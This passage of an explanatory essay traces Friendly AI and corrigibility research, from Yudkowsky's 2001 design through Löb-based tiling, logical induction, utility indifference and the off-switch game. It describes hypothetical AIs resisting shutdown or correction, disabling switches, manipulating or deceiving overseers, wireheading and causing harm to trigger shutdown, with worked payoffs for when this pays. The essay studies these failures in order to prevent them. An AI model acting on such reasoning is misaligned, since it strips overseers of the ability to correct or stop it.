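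The same AI gives up subgoals easily. It won't drop a subgoal S1 for no reason, but it will agree in advance to a rule that drops S1 if evidence turns up that S1 does not lead to G1. It expects such evidence only if S1 really is useless, so protecting S1 from the evidence would harm G1. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat supergoals the same way, which requires a supergoal to be an attempt at something beyond itself, so that it can turn out to be wrong.

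### Four responses to "Love thy mommy and daddy"

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with four short dialogues. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI takes this to mean it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer.

The AI in the opening dialogue has fixed goals, and it intends to turn the universe into copies of its programmer. The programmer says he meant something else and tries to revise the goals. The AI answers that a revision would make it much less likely that the universe becomes copies of him. When he objects that this isn't what he meant by "love", the AI proceeds anyway, because it has no reason to care what he meant.

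An obvious fix is to add a higher goal of making the programmer satisfied with the AI's goals. The AI now listens to him and agrees that the copies were foolish. But it can achieve the new goal most fully by rewiring his brain and then converting whole galaxies into brains that are satisfied with AI. He objects that changing what satisfies him defeats the purpose. The AI recognizes that he is unhappy, but replies that the rewiring will soon make him completely satisfied with that too.

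In Yudkowsky's next version, the AI considers where the programmer's words come from. It treats them as evidence of what a sane version of the programmer wants, and it assumes that his later statements rest on better knowledge than his earlier ones. It accepts his correction immediately, but by then it has already transformed the Midwest.

In the final dialogue the AI arrives at the same silly interpretation but considers that it may be wrong. It has practiced on imaginary failures of this kind, in exercises that Yudkowsky called wisdom tournaments. It has learned that waiting ten seconds does far less harm than destroying the Midwest by accident, so it asks the programmer whether he really wants a universe full of copies of himself. He does not, and the AI strengthens the habits that led it to ask.

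None of these AIs understands the instruction. The last one does no damage because it doubts its interpretation and weighs the harm of a delay against the harm of a mistake. The dialogues explain the design, but Yudkowsky invented them, so they aren't evidence that it would work. He also gave the AI a question that anyone could answer, but a superintelligence might have to ask about plans that no programmer could follow, and it would then learn much less from a quick "yes" or "no".

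### Three ways to represent a goal

The second and third dialogues differ in what the AI takes its goal to be. Yudkowsky explained the difference by imagining that the AI stores its idea of Friendliness in a concept labeled G0025. The concept contains a description, which begins with fulfilling people's requests and not violating their wishes. The AI can relate to this description in three ways:

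| What the AI tries to achieve | Result |
|---|---|
| Whatever description G0025 contains at the time | The AI can swap in an easier description and count that as success |
| The present description, taken as correct by definition | The AI has no reason to cheat, but it resists the programmers' improvements |
| The real thing that the description tries to capture | The AI accepts improvements and gains nothing by editing the description |

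Replacing the description with an easier one is an example of wireheading, in which an AI satisfies the indicator of success instead of achieving success. Treating the present description as correct by definition prevents this, because a future in which the AI pursues something easier does not fit that description. But a future in which the programmers have improved the description does not fit it either. An AI can distinguish corrections to the description from corruptions of it only if it aims at what the description is meant to describe.

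Yudkowsky compared this with ordinary beliefs. An AI can change the color in its concept of the sky from blue to green, but the sky will stay blue. He thought that an AI that confused its thoughts with the world would soon discover the error. If it decided that a hot stove was cool, it would expect cool readings from its sensors and get hot ones. To keep up the delusion, it would have to falsify the readings too, which it would do only in a deliberate and suicidal attempt to ignore reality.

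The comparison is weaker for goals. A hot stove will burn a robot's hand whatever anyone believes, but no instrument measures Friendliness. In the simplest version of the design, the AI can check its idea of Friendliness only against what the programmers tell it, so it has no way to detect a mistake that they share.

Attaching probabilities to the AI's goals is not enough either. A system could give each supergoal a number and change the numbers when certain signals arrive. It would behave exactly like a system that pursues several goals with different strengths, even if its designers called the numbers probabilities. Yudkowsky warned that calling such a strength a probability "doesn't make it one". The system would probably pursue the signals that change the numbers, which would recreate the higher goal from the second dialogue. To avoid this, the AI must treat a signal as evidence of something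 that doesn't change when anyone tampers with the signal.

### How the AI learns from what programmers tell it

Yudkowsky described a modest AI that companies might use for data mining. It fulfills users' requests because it is 98% confident that doing so is Friendly. The remaining 2% uncertainty lets it learn exceptions. Users press a button when they are happy, and the programmers can type in that the AI has been unFriendly. After several bad cases, it might form a rule that fulfilling a request from Saddam Hussein leads to unFriendliness.

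He used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to show how much a programmer's opinion should count. Suppose the AI is 90% sure that some action is Friendly. Picture 100,000 equally likely possible worlds, sorted by whether the action really is Friendly and by what the programmer says about it:

| | Programmer calls it Friendly | Programmer calls it unFriendly | Programmer says nothing | Total |
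|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| Action is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

If the programmer approves, the AI must be in one of the 72,100 worlds in the "Friendly" column. The chance that the action really is Friendly rises from 90% to

72,000 / (72,000 + 100) = 99.86%

If the programmer disapproves, the chance that the action is unFriendly rises from 10% to

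9,000 / (9,000 + 9) = 99.90%

If the programmer says nothing, the chance that the action is Friendly still rises a little:

17,991 / (17,991 + 900) = 95.24%

Silence counts as mild consent because this programmer comments on 91% of unFriendly actions but only about 80% of Friendly ones. Yudkowsky called this an unintended consequence of the numbers. It would be dangerous if the AI did not check whether anyone was watching. A sleeping programmer will say nothing whether or not the action is Friendly, so the probability that it is Friendly should stay at 90%.

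A change to the table shows why this AI has no reason to seek approval by deceit. Suppose it disguises the action so well that the programmer would approve of 9,000 of the 10,000 unFriendly cases instead of 100. An approval now leaves the AI slightly less confident than when it started:

72,000 / (72,000 + 9,000) = 88.9%

Tricking people into approving an action would satisfy an AI that wanted approval for its own sake, but an AI that wants to know whether the action is Friendly would only make their approval useless as evidence.

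### Why the remaining doubt matters

Yudkowsky then considered an AI whose description of Friendliness has a 90% chance of being correct. If a planned future has a 90% chance of fitting the description, he put its chance of really being Friendly at

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

The 81% figure is the chance that the description is correct and the future fits it. It is a minimum, because a future might be Friendly even if the description is wrong.

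In most decisions this doubt makes no difference, because it applies about equally to every option. It matters when the AI considers something that would stop it from learning more, such as cutting off contact with the programmers. An AI that knows more about Friendliness is more likely to achieve it, so losing the programmers makes the AI less likely to get the last 10% right. The AI can conclude this without knowing what the last 10% contains.

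Yudkowsky also gave a simpler version for a less intelligent AI. In it, the AI cannot tell whether Friendliness is X or Y, and asking the programmers raises its chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 90%, whichever answer is right.

The AI thus wants to listen because it doubts its goals. Yudkowsky rejected giving it a separate goal of letting programmers make changes. He called that approach adversarial and failure-prone because an AI could satisfy such a goal in perverse ways, as the second dialogue showed. Alignment researchers now call an AI's willingness to accept correction "corrigibility", and some later formalized the argument from doubt as the "off-switch game".

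As the AI becomes more confident, it has less reason to consult the programmers. If its own guess has a 99% chance of being correct, they can raise that chance by at most one percentage point, and even a short delay may do more harm than that improvement is worth. This is not a problem if the AI's confidence is justified, but an AI that is confident and wrong will stop asking the programmers when it most needs their correction.

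### A limit on trust

A young AI gets the numbers in the table from its programmers. They tell it what is Friendly, and they also tell it that they are reliable judges of what is Friendly. Yudkowsky saw nothing wrong with this circularity as long as what the programmers say is true. If they give each of 100 statements a 95% chance of being true and 95 of them turn out to be true, the AI is right to believe them.

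But the circle limits how far the programmers can make the AI trust them. Untrustworthy programmers would also say that they were trustworthy, so saying it proves nothing. Yudkowsky imagined a mature AI that reads about human nature on the internet and decides there is at least a 0.2% chance that its programmers' flattering beliefs about themselves have led them to vastly overstate their confidence in everything. From then on, it gives no statement more than 99.8% confidence on their word alone.

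The programmers cannot avoid this by hiding their opinions among the AI's other beliefs or in its source code, because the AI will eventually realize who put them there. Exaggerating their confidence doesn't help either. If they claim 99% confidence in 100 statements and only 95 are true, the AI will start to read "99%" as 95%.

A deliberate lie by the programmers would do far more damage than an honest mistake. If they are honestly wrong about one question, the AI can still use the methods they taught it for finding errors, because the mistake doesn't imply that those methods are wrong too. But programmers who lie might also have tampered with the methods that would expose them. If the AI catches them lying about something basic, and telling further lies to support it, it may have to discard nearly everything they taught it. Yudkowsky called such an event a philosophical crisis.

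He did not consider the limit a flaw in his design, since it applies whenever anyone tells an intelligent machine anything. But it makes the programmers' honesty part of the engineering. They can't give the AI the ability to doubt its goals and also forbid it to use that ability.

### Shapers and anchors

The AI will eventually question how the programmers know what is Friendly. Yudkowsky began with the simple case of an AI controlling a city's traffic. The programmers go through some four thousand vehicles one at a time, telling the AI that each should travel at 40 miles per hour. Vehicle 4,145 then appears just as a falling refrigerator hits all the programmers, so nobody gives the AI a speed for it. The AI will probably guess 40, based on the pattern in the earlier instructions. It might even stick to 40 if a programmer had said, with only 0.001% confidence, that this vehicle should go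 at 39. The AI has begun, to a tiny degree, to form its own view of what it should do.

The AI would need to learn what produces people's moral judgments as well as the judgments themselves. Yudkowsky gave the example of a proposal that requests from people whose last names begin with P should count half as much as anyone else's. Most people reject this at once because they see no reason for it. When the proposer says that she will be miserable if these people are equal citizens, most people answer that everyone counts equally. She then claims that people with such names are responsible for 90% of all mime performances and deserve what they get, which at least offers a relevant difference, though as far as Yudkowsky knew the claim was false.

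He used "shaper" for anything that produces or changes moral conclusions in this way. The belief in equality is a shaper, and so is the deeper expectation that treating people differently requires a difference between them. An AI that learned its programmers' shapers could predict what they would say about a new case and correct their mistakes. In the driving parable, a programmer might tell the AI that people should drive on the left. The AI could trace this to his concern for human life and a false belief about accidents, then keep the concern and replace the belief.

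People often can't say why they think something is wrong. Yudkowsky therefore let programmers mark a judgment as an "anchor", which tells the AI that the judgment probably has reasons they have not identified. If the one argument they gave fails, the AI looks for other reasons behind the judgment instead of immediately dropping it. He warned programmers against using anchors as a safety lock, for example by giving "don't kill humans" the highest possible certainty. An AI that found anchors everywhere would correctly conclude that its programmers were nervous. If it also had reason to think their nervousness was misplaced, it would discount all the anchors together.

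Learning shapers requires a good deal of intelligence. Yudkowsky admitted that a young AI's guesses about them might be useless, and might still be useless when a hard takeoff first became possible. This is a serious gap in a design meant for the worst case. According to a summary of the book on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, his safeguard was a "controlled ascent", in which the programmers ask the AI to delay its takeoff while they catch up. This safeguard works only if the AI is already Friendly enough to agree.

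### Correcting the design itself

The programmers might also have made a mistake in the theory of shapers, or in the architecture of the whole goal system. Yudkowsky proposed "causal validity semantics" to handle such mistakes. He illustrated it with an AI typing the word "friendly". After the AI types "f" and "r", something unexpected inserts a "q". The AI may check whether "frqendly" is better, but unless it has a specific reason to think so, it deletes the "q" and continues with the original plan.

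He wanted the AI to see itself in the same way, as the result of a plan that may have gone wrong between its makers' intentions and its code. The equivalent of the "q" could be a programmer's typing error, a burst of radiation that flips a bit in the computer's memory, or a goal system that doesn't do what its designers expected. Even if the programmers decided that causal validity semantics had been a mistake, the AI would ideally agree and rewrite itself without it.

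Removing the "q" is easy because everyone knows how to spell "friendly". It is harder to decide which of a programmer's instructions are intended and which are slips. The AI in the third dialogue follows what a sane version of its programmer wants, so it needs a concept of sanity. If that concept is wrong, the mechanism meant to make the AI accept corrections could lead it to dismiss a genuine order to stop as a typing error.

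Yudkowsky also found a philosophical difficulty in the principle behind causal validity, that an effect cannot be more valid than its causes. An AI's purpose can be traced back through its programmers and their evolution to a time before life, when nothing had a purpose, so at some point something without validity must have produced something with it. He replied that anyone who applies the principle to everything will end up eliminating the principle as well. In its place he proposed "renormalization", in which the AI uses all its shapers together to judge each one, much as people use the rest of their beliefs to examine a doubtful one. He admitted he was "slightly shaky on this part" and called his conclusion very tentative as of April 2001.

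He also had to say what the word "Friendliness" ultimately refers to. He wanted it to rest on traits nearly all humans share, leaving out the programmers' personal beliefs. He argued that if we could superimpose everyone's traits, altruism would add up and selfishness would largely cancel out, because each person's selfishness centers on someone different. Favoritism toward a nation or a religion might not cancel as fully, since millions of people share it.

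### An outline without an algorithm

Yudkowsky listed requirements for a correctable AI, but he gave no algorithm for meeting them, and nobody knew how to build such a machine. He filled in the table of possible worlds by hand, and he told readers that his diagrams resembled an AI's thoughts about as much as a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind. Above all, he did not explain how a program would come to aim at something outside itself rather than at its programmers' keystrokes. He was right that this difference matters, and his warning about false probabilities gives later designers a useful test.

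Goertzel's praise for the book appears on its opening page, but within a year he had published a different plan. In an essay on the morality of AI, Goertzel (2002) distinguished basic values from the more specific ones that people derive from them. Nearly all cultures value human life, for example, but they disagree about capital punishment. He believed that minds naturally form hierarchies in which abstract ideas control more concrete ones. In his view, Yudkowsky had put a very concrete value, being good to humans, above more general ones. An AI that kept redesigning itself would soon rearrange such a hierarchy, and its Friendliness might not survive.

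Goertzel wanted programmers to wire in abstract values that a machine can measure, such as creating new patterns and preserving valuable old ones. Teachers would then train the AI to value life and happiness, and therefore to be good to humans. He planned for teachers to do this in his own system, Novamente, by raising the level of a component called a PleasureNode when the AI was among living things or happy people.

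Goertzel granted that his theory of the mind was a hypothesis and that he and Yudkowsky were both relying on intuition. In his objection, he also treats Friendliness as a more definite goal than it was in the 2001 design, where the AI aims at something it has only partly described. His training method is also vulnerable to wireheading. He wrote that the simplest goal of his system is to increase the satisfaction of its PleasureNode, so a clever version might take control of the node and ignore the people. New patterns could also exist without any people.

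Goertzel did identify a problem that Yudkowsky's design shares. A young AI has no concept of life or happiness, so programmers cannot point to those concepts in its code. Goertzel expected that by the time the AI had formed them, its mind would be too complex for anyone to find them easily or attach anything to them safely. Similarly, an AI that is meant to aim at Friendliness needs some concept of Friendliness before it can have doubts about it.

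### Yudkowsky's later verdict

In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that in his first attempt at the problem he had looked for a utility function that people could correct and that would remain correctable while the AI rewrote itself. He did not name the 2001 book there, but external reference semantics was supposed to solve this problem. He had made up his own terms because he didn't know the standard ones, and he wrote that his younger self "didn't get the theory right on his first try, not even close". He still thought the effort was worthwhile because it gave him a language for describing solutions, and he could see in it the foundations of coherent extrapolated volition.

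Yudkowsky criticized his attitude more harshly than his theory. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled realizing in late 2002 that his 1997 AI proposals, so far as they made sense, would have been fatal. Even in 2001, after noticing the problem of Friendly AI, he had not stopped to say that he wasn't ready to build anything. He had argued carefully for accepting the risk of a fundamental mistake, but had never felt that failure was a real possibility. He now thought he should have refused to go ahead until he knew positively that it was safe.

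Readers disagreed about how much of the book was still useful. In an online thread titled *cfai doc in siai faq*, one called it obsolete and said that coherent extrapolated volition had largely replaced it. Another thought everyone should read it because it is full of specific suggestions that most writers on machine ethics could not match. The charge of obsolescence is only partly fair, because coherent extrapolated volition mainly addresses what the goal should be, while most of the 2001 design concerns how an AI could hold any goal and still accept correction.

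After 2004 Yudkowsky moved toward proof. *Technical definitions of FAI*, a post he wrote to a mailing list, divided Friendly AI into four problems. Researchers had to define a class of invariants, or properties that stay the same through every change, that they could prove a self-improving machine would keep to. They also had to design a machine that proves this about itself, find a reliable way to translate a human intention into an invariant, and intend something good. None of these problems requires the AI to doubt its goal.

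## Later mathematics: goals that survive self-modification and accept correction

Yudkowsky required a Friendly AI to keep its goal through every rewrite of its own program, but also to let people change that goal if they had got it wrong. These two requirements are in tension. His 2001 book described both in prose. About ten years later, researchers at MIRI and elsewhere began to state them as mathematical problems and found that the simplest solutions fail. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's technical agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, puts the two requirements under separate headings, as "highly reliable" and "error-tolerant" agent designs.

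### Löb's theorem

In 2004 Yudkowsky called keeping a goal fixed the easy part, at least in theory, but by 2013 he had found a serious difficulty in it. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) treated self-modification as a case of one agent building another. An agent "tiles" if it approves of building a successor much like itself, with the same goal, which will in turn approve of a similar successor, and so on, like identical tiles across a floor. They refined the work with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, and again at a workshop the following April.

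An agent that acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal has trouble approving even a successor that reasons exactly as it does. The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb formulated in 1955.

Let T be a proof system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Write □P for "T proves P". Logicians can code proofs as numbers, so □P is itself a statement about numbers, and T can derive facts about its own proofs. Anyone who trusts T believes □P → P for every statement P: if T proves it, it is true. Löb showed that T can prove this about a particular statement only if it can already prove the statement itself:

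If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

Logicians also write the theorem on one line, as □(□P → P) → □P. The proof is short:

1. Construct a sentence S that amounts to "If T proves S, then P is true."
2. Suppose T proves S. T can check that proof, so it also proves that S has a proof. From these two results it derives P. So if T proves S, T proves P.
3. By assumption, T proves that P is true if P has a proof. Adding step 2, T proves that P is true if S has a proof.
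4. But that statement is S. T has therefore proved S, and by step 2 it proves P.

Löb's theorem implies Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Let P be "0 = 1". If T proved its own consistency, it would prove that 0 = 1 has no proof, and therefore that 0 = 1 is true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, T would then also prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

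### Why an agent cannot vouch for its equal

Suppose that agent A has a goal G, and that it performs an action b only if T proves b → G, meaning that the action leads to the goal. A is thinking of building B, which will be faster, will know more and will follow the same rule. Before building B, A has to prove that whatever B does will lead to G. Its reasoning runs into trouble at the last step:

1. A reads B's program and proves that B will do b only if T proves b → G.
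2. So if B does b, A can conclude □(b → G).
3. A needs to conclude b → G, that the action really does lead to the goal.
4. To get there, it needs □(b → G) → (b → G). By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T can already prove lead to G.

A can therefore approve B only by proving in advance that each thing B might do is good, which defeats the purpose of building B. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can still expect the grandmaster to win. An AI that improves itself needs the same kind of confidence in a successor whose particular decisions it can't foresee. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda lists this problem as "Vingean reflection", after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

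Requiring a proof of safety for every proposed rewrite runs into the obstacle. Some safe rewrites will have no proof, but an AI could do without them. The more serious problem is that the AI cannot prove in general that its successor's proofs are reliable, even when the successor uses the same proof system.

This problem has partial solutions. A can trust B if A's system is stronger, consisting of B's system plus the axiom that everything B's system proves is true. But B can trust only a successor with a still weaker system, so an AI that starts with a hundred such axioms stacked up can approve only a hundred rewrites this way. Alternatively, A could accept any successor that keeps the same proof-checking code, without reasoning about whether the successor's actions will be good. The AI could then never improve that code, and it would be trusting its successor for being similar rather than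 for being right.

The obstacle applies to agents that require proof before they act, so it does not show that real machines will lose their goals when they rewrite themselves, or that they will refuse to rewrite themselves. But it counts against Yudkowsky's 2004 remark, because the most direct way to make "the goal survives" precise failed for an AI that was only meant to make a copy of itself that could keep learning.

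### Probabilities instead of proofs

People usually judge a colleague likely to be trustworthy without proving it. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not block an agent that reasons with probabilities, though he did not show that such an agent would tile. The agent can be 99% sure that T's theorems are true without a proof of this in T.

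An agent of this kind needs sensible probabilities for mathematical statements, but ordinary probability theory doesn't supply them. It assumes that a reasoner immediately gives every provable statement a probability of 1, as if working out the consequences of its beliefs took no time. A real machine may have its successor's program and still be unable to predict what that program will do.

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI proposed a standard for such reasoners in *Logical Induction* (2016). *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the standard using a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. The reasoner sets new prices every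 day while a slow deductive process settles one statement after another.

Take statements of the form "digit number n of π is a 7", for digits that nobody has computed yet. About one digit in ten is a 7 as far as anyone has checked. If the reasoner prices all these shares at 50 cents, a trader can sell them, and will on average make

$0.50 − (0.1 × $1) = $0.40

on each. By repeating this, the trader would get as rich as it liked. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader can do this to it, provided that the trader risks only a limited sum and uses a reasonably fast program. To meet the standard, the reasoner has to move its price to about 10 cents long before it can compute the digits.

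Garrabrant and his colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the standard. They proved that any reasoner meeting it, among other things, learns patterns faster than deduction can confirm them and trusts its own future reasoning. Roughly, if it supposes that its later self will give a statement a probability above 90%, it will now give that statement a probability of about 90% or more. This self-trust is close to what agent A needed and could not prove.

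The standard rules out only unlimited profits, so a trader may take a million dollars from the reasoner before the prices improve. A logical inductor can therefore be badly wrong for any finite length of time, and people relying on a powerful AI might not survive one early mistake about its successor. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and *Logical Induction* compares it with Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can run. Nor does a theory of belief determine what an agent should do or build. The paper presents logical induction as "a first step" toward a theory of limited agents that reason about themselves.

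Demski and colleagues took up tiling again in 2025, more than eight years later. They used versions of updateless decision theory to present basic results for agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned what it now knows, which gives it less reason to want its later self to behave differently. They described their results as a sketch, so there is still no finished theory of when one agent can trust another that knows more.

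### "Provably Friendly" AI and its critics

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, repeated Goertzel's 2010 objections about physics and the definition of Friendliness. They added that a proof would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics, and that it might hold only in a particular environment, which someone would also have to formalize.

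They also found it implausible on its face that people could be very certain about the future behavior of beings far more intelligent than themselves, though they wrote that they would love to be wrong. In the meantime they proposed ways to improve the odds, such as teaching an AI ethics in stages as one teaches a child, keeping the early rounds of self-improvement slow with many people involved, and creating a community of AIs that support one another. They also wanted developers to build advanced AI before technology let people who cared little about ethics rush ahead by brute force.

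The defenders of proof wanted to prove only that a rewrite leaves the AI's goal unchanged, not that all would go well. That is a claim about a program, which is easier to reason about than the weather or the stock market. Yudkowsky had already separated this problem from the problems of intending something good and translating that intention into a form the AI can preserve. Goertzel and Pitt's objection about defining Friendliness applies to the translation, and a proof of stability doesn't require such a definition.

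Defenders also think that nothing weaker than proof will do when an AI rewrites itself very many times. Suppose each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of spoiling the goal. The chance that the goal survives a million rewrites is

(1 − 0.000001)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If each rewrite has even a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting a system's goals, the chance that they survive a billion rewrites is practically zero. Ordinary testing can hardly establish that the risk from a change is as low as one in a million, let alone one in a billion, but a mathematical proof might.

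This calculation depends on the errors being independent and permanent. An AI that notices and repairs damage, as Yudkowsky wanted in 2001, could survive many small errors. An AI might also make a few large, carefully checked changes instead of a billion small ones. Goertzel and Pitt's point about physics still partly holds. Agent A in the tiling problem has to prove that its actions lead to G, and if G is a state of the world rather than of a program, the proof needs premises about the world that nobody can be certain of. The defenders can at most hope to prove that the AI will keep trying to achieve the same goal, which would not make it Friendly if the goal were mistaken.

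### A button the AI neither guards nor presses

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) gave the other demand, that an AI accept correction, its current name. The paper defines a corrigible AI as one that tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and makes sure that any new agents it creates are corrigible too.

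They rejected giving an AI an ordinary goal and then penalizing it for deceiving people or blocking the off switch. An AI that would gain from misleading its programmers will look for ways to influence them that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Even if the search finds nothing, the programmers have built a machine that searches for ways to harm them. They wrote that if a toaster design burns the bread, nobody should respond by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

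They studied the problem in a small model with a shutdown button. The AI takes an action, sees whether the programmers press the button, and takes another action. It has a normal utility function, which is the programmers' fallible first attempt at stating what they want, and a shutdown utility function, which rewards it for stopping safely. The task is to combine the two so that the AI:

1. shuts down if someone presses the button;
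2. has no reason to prevent the pressing;
3. has no reason to cause it;
4. builds other agents only if they obey the button too;
5. otherwise pursues its normal goal.

The obvious combination is to use the normal function unless someone presses the button and the shutdown function if someone does. Some made-up numbers show what goes wrong. Let normal work be worth 100 and an obedient shutdown 20, with a 10% chance that someone presses. The AI then expects

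(0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 20) = 92

The AI would give up almost 8 units of value to make sure that nobody presses the button. If the programmers raise the value of shutdown to 500, the AI will want them to press it. Soares and colleagues pointed out that an AI unable to reach its own button might then do harm to frighten the programmers into pressing it. The AI has no preference only if both outcomes are worth exactly 100, and that balance will not last. If the AI wins a lottery and can do more with its time, it again has a reason to prevent its shutdown.

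Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed a way to maintain the balance. He imagined a person sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest sign of defection. A very intelligent AI would simply take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted to remove its motive for doing this by making it indifferent to whether the explosives go off. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyzed, the AI receives compensation whenever someone presses the button, equal to

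(expected normal utility if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown utility if someone does)

The programmers recalculate this for every action the AI might take, so being shut down is always worth exactly as much to the AI as carrying on. The AI stops when someone presses the button, and it will not give up even a little utility to make a press more or less likely.

It will not pay a tiny price to keep the button working either. Soares and colleagues described an AI that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It can write software that halts the machines when someone presses the button, or software that ignores the button and is slightly easier to produce. With made-up numbers, the choice looks like this:

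| | Normal utility, not pressed | Shutdown utility, pressed | Compensation | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the button | 99 | 20 | 79 | 99 |
| Machines ignore the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

To gain a single point, the AI chooses the machines that ignore the button. Raising the penalty for a failed shutdown doesn't help, because the compensation grows by the same amount and cancels the increase. The AI would give up its shutdown behavior just as readily when rewriting its own code. To remain correctable, an AI must want to keep accepting correction. One of the requirements in Arbital's *Utility indifference* for a switch between two goals is that the AI must want to preserve the switch even if it can modify itself.

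The compensation also gives the AI a reason to get itself shut down after bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal utility if the button isn't pressed is 10, and the AI receives the same amount as compensation when it shuts down after tails. It therefore builds the arm, although the arm doesn't change how the coin lands. An AI that couldn't reach its button might instead commit to doing something destructive after every bad outcome, so that people would shut it down.

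Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about what happens if nobody presses the button might stop the AI from managing the news. The machinery problem seemed harder to them because it follows directly from the compensation. They also admitted that nobody had defined "shut down" for a capable machine. An AI halfway through constructing a building may endanger people nearby if it stops immediately, but it may need to keep running for days to leave the site safe. They concluded that no solution to the shutdown problem existed.

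### The off-switch game

Indifference at best removes the AI's reason to resist. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) sought a design that would give the AI a positive reason to leave its off switch working. Their robot tries to maximize a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is, and it treats her decision to press the switch as evidence about her utility. The idea is close to the one behind Yudkowsky's external reference semantics, but the paper includes a proof.

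The robot moves first. It can carry out a plan immediately and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. The human knows which, and switching off is worth 0. The robot compares its options:

- Acting immediately: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −20) = −2
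- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to a perfect judge, who stops only bad plans: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6
- Deferring to a judge who errs 20% of the time: (0.6 × 0.8 × 10) + (0.4 × 0.2 × −20) = 3.2

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks its plan could turn out well or badly. The human's decision carries information that the robot lacks, and the robot can use that information only if it leaves its off switch working. This gives it a reason to defer even to a human who makes mistakes.

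The robot gains from deferring only because her decision depends on how good the plan is. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. It would have no reason to preserve her access to the switch, because her decision would carry no information about the plan.

Now let the robot be certain that the plan is worth +10. Acting immediately gives it 10. Deferring to the judge who errs 20% of the time gives it

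0.8 × 10 = 8

The robot no longer has a reason to defer, and it would give up as much as 2 units of utility to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if a robot is certain of the human's preferences, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

The robot doesn't need to be certain to bypass the judge. Let p be its probability that the plan is good. With the same judge, acting is worth 30p − 20 and deferring is worth 12p − 4. The robot therefore bypasses her when p is above 8/9, or about 89%, and switches itself off without asking when p is below 1/3.

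People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has fairly accurate information about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. But an AI much more intelligent than adults may rate their judgment as we rate the toddler's.

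Later papers rebuild the game with more standard tools. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a chance move at the start determines what the plan is worth, which makes the robot's doubt part of the game itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the robot's choice as a signal to the human. This model has the same weakness, since a robot that is too sure of what the human wants, and knows her to be irrational, has less incentive to defer.

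### When the AI has nothing left to ask

A robot in the off-switch game, like the AI in Yudkowsky's 2001 design, has less reason to consult people as it grows more confident. Alignment researchers call the end point of this process "fully updated deference". Once the AI has learned everything it expects to learn from its overseers, it has no reason to defer to them, and it will pursue its best estimate of what they want even while they try to stop it.

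This kind of doubt also doesn't cover every way the estimate can be wrong. Soares and colleagues made this point in 2015, before the off-switch game appeared. They imagined an AI whose programmers tell it to maximize people's internal satisfaction. The programmers assume that they can express dissatisfaction if the AI does something alarming. The AI is uncertain and eager to learn, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it doubts only which drug works better. Nothing it could learn would lead it to doubt that it should maximize satisfaction.

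The off-switch game avoids this by assumption. The robot's goal is the human's actual utility, and the robot starts with a sound idea of how her choices relate to it. In a real machine, programmers have to specify that relationship, and if they get it wrong, more evidence may only make the machine more confident in a bad conclusion. They would then need to correct the learning rule itself, but a machine that relies on the rule will use it to interpret their objections.

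An AI may also stop deferring while it is still unsure. *The Veto Variable* (2026) highlights a condition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stated themselves, that the human must not be just one of several sources of the same information. If the AI can get the information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch and do so before deciding. In the example above, deferring to the fallible judge was worth 3.2. Suppose that the robot could instead disable the switch and study the plan until it knew for certain whether the plan was good, and that this reduced the payoff by 1. That option would be worth 6 − 1 = 5, so the robot would choose it, even though it began with a 40% chance of being badly wrong.

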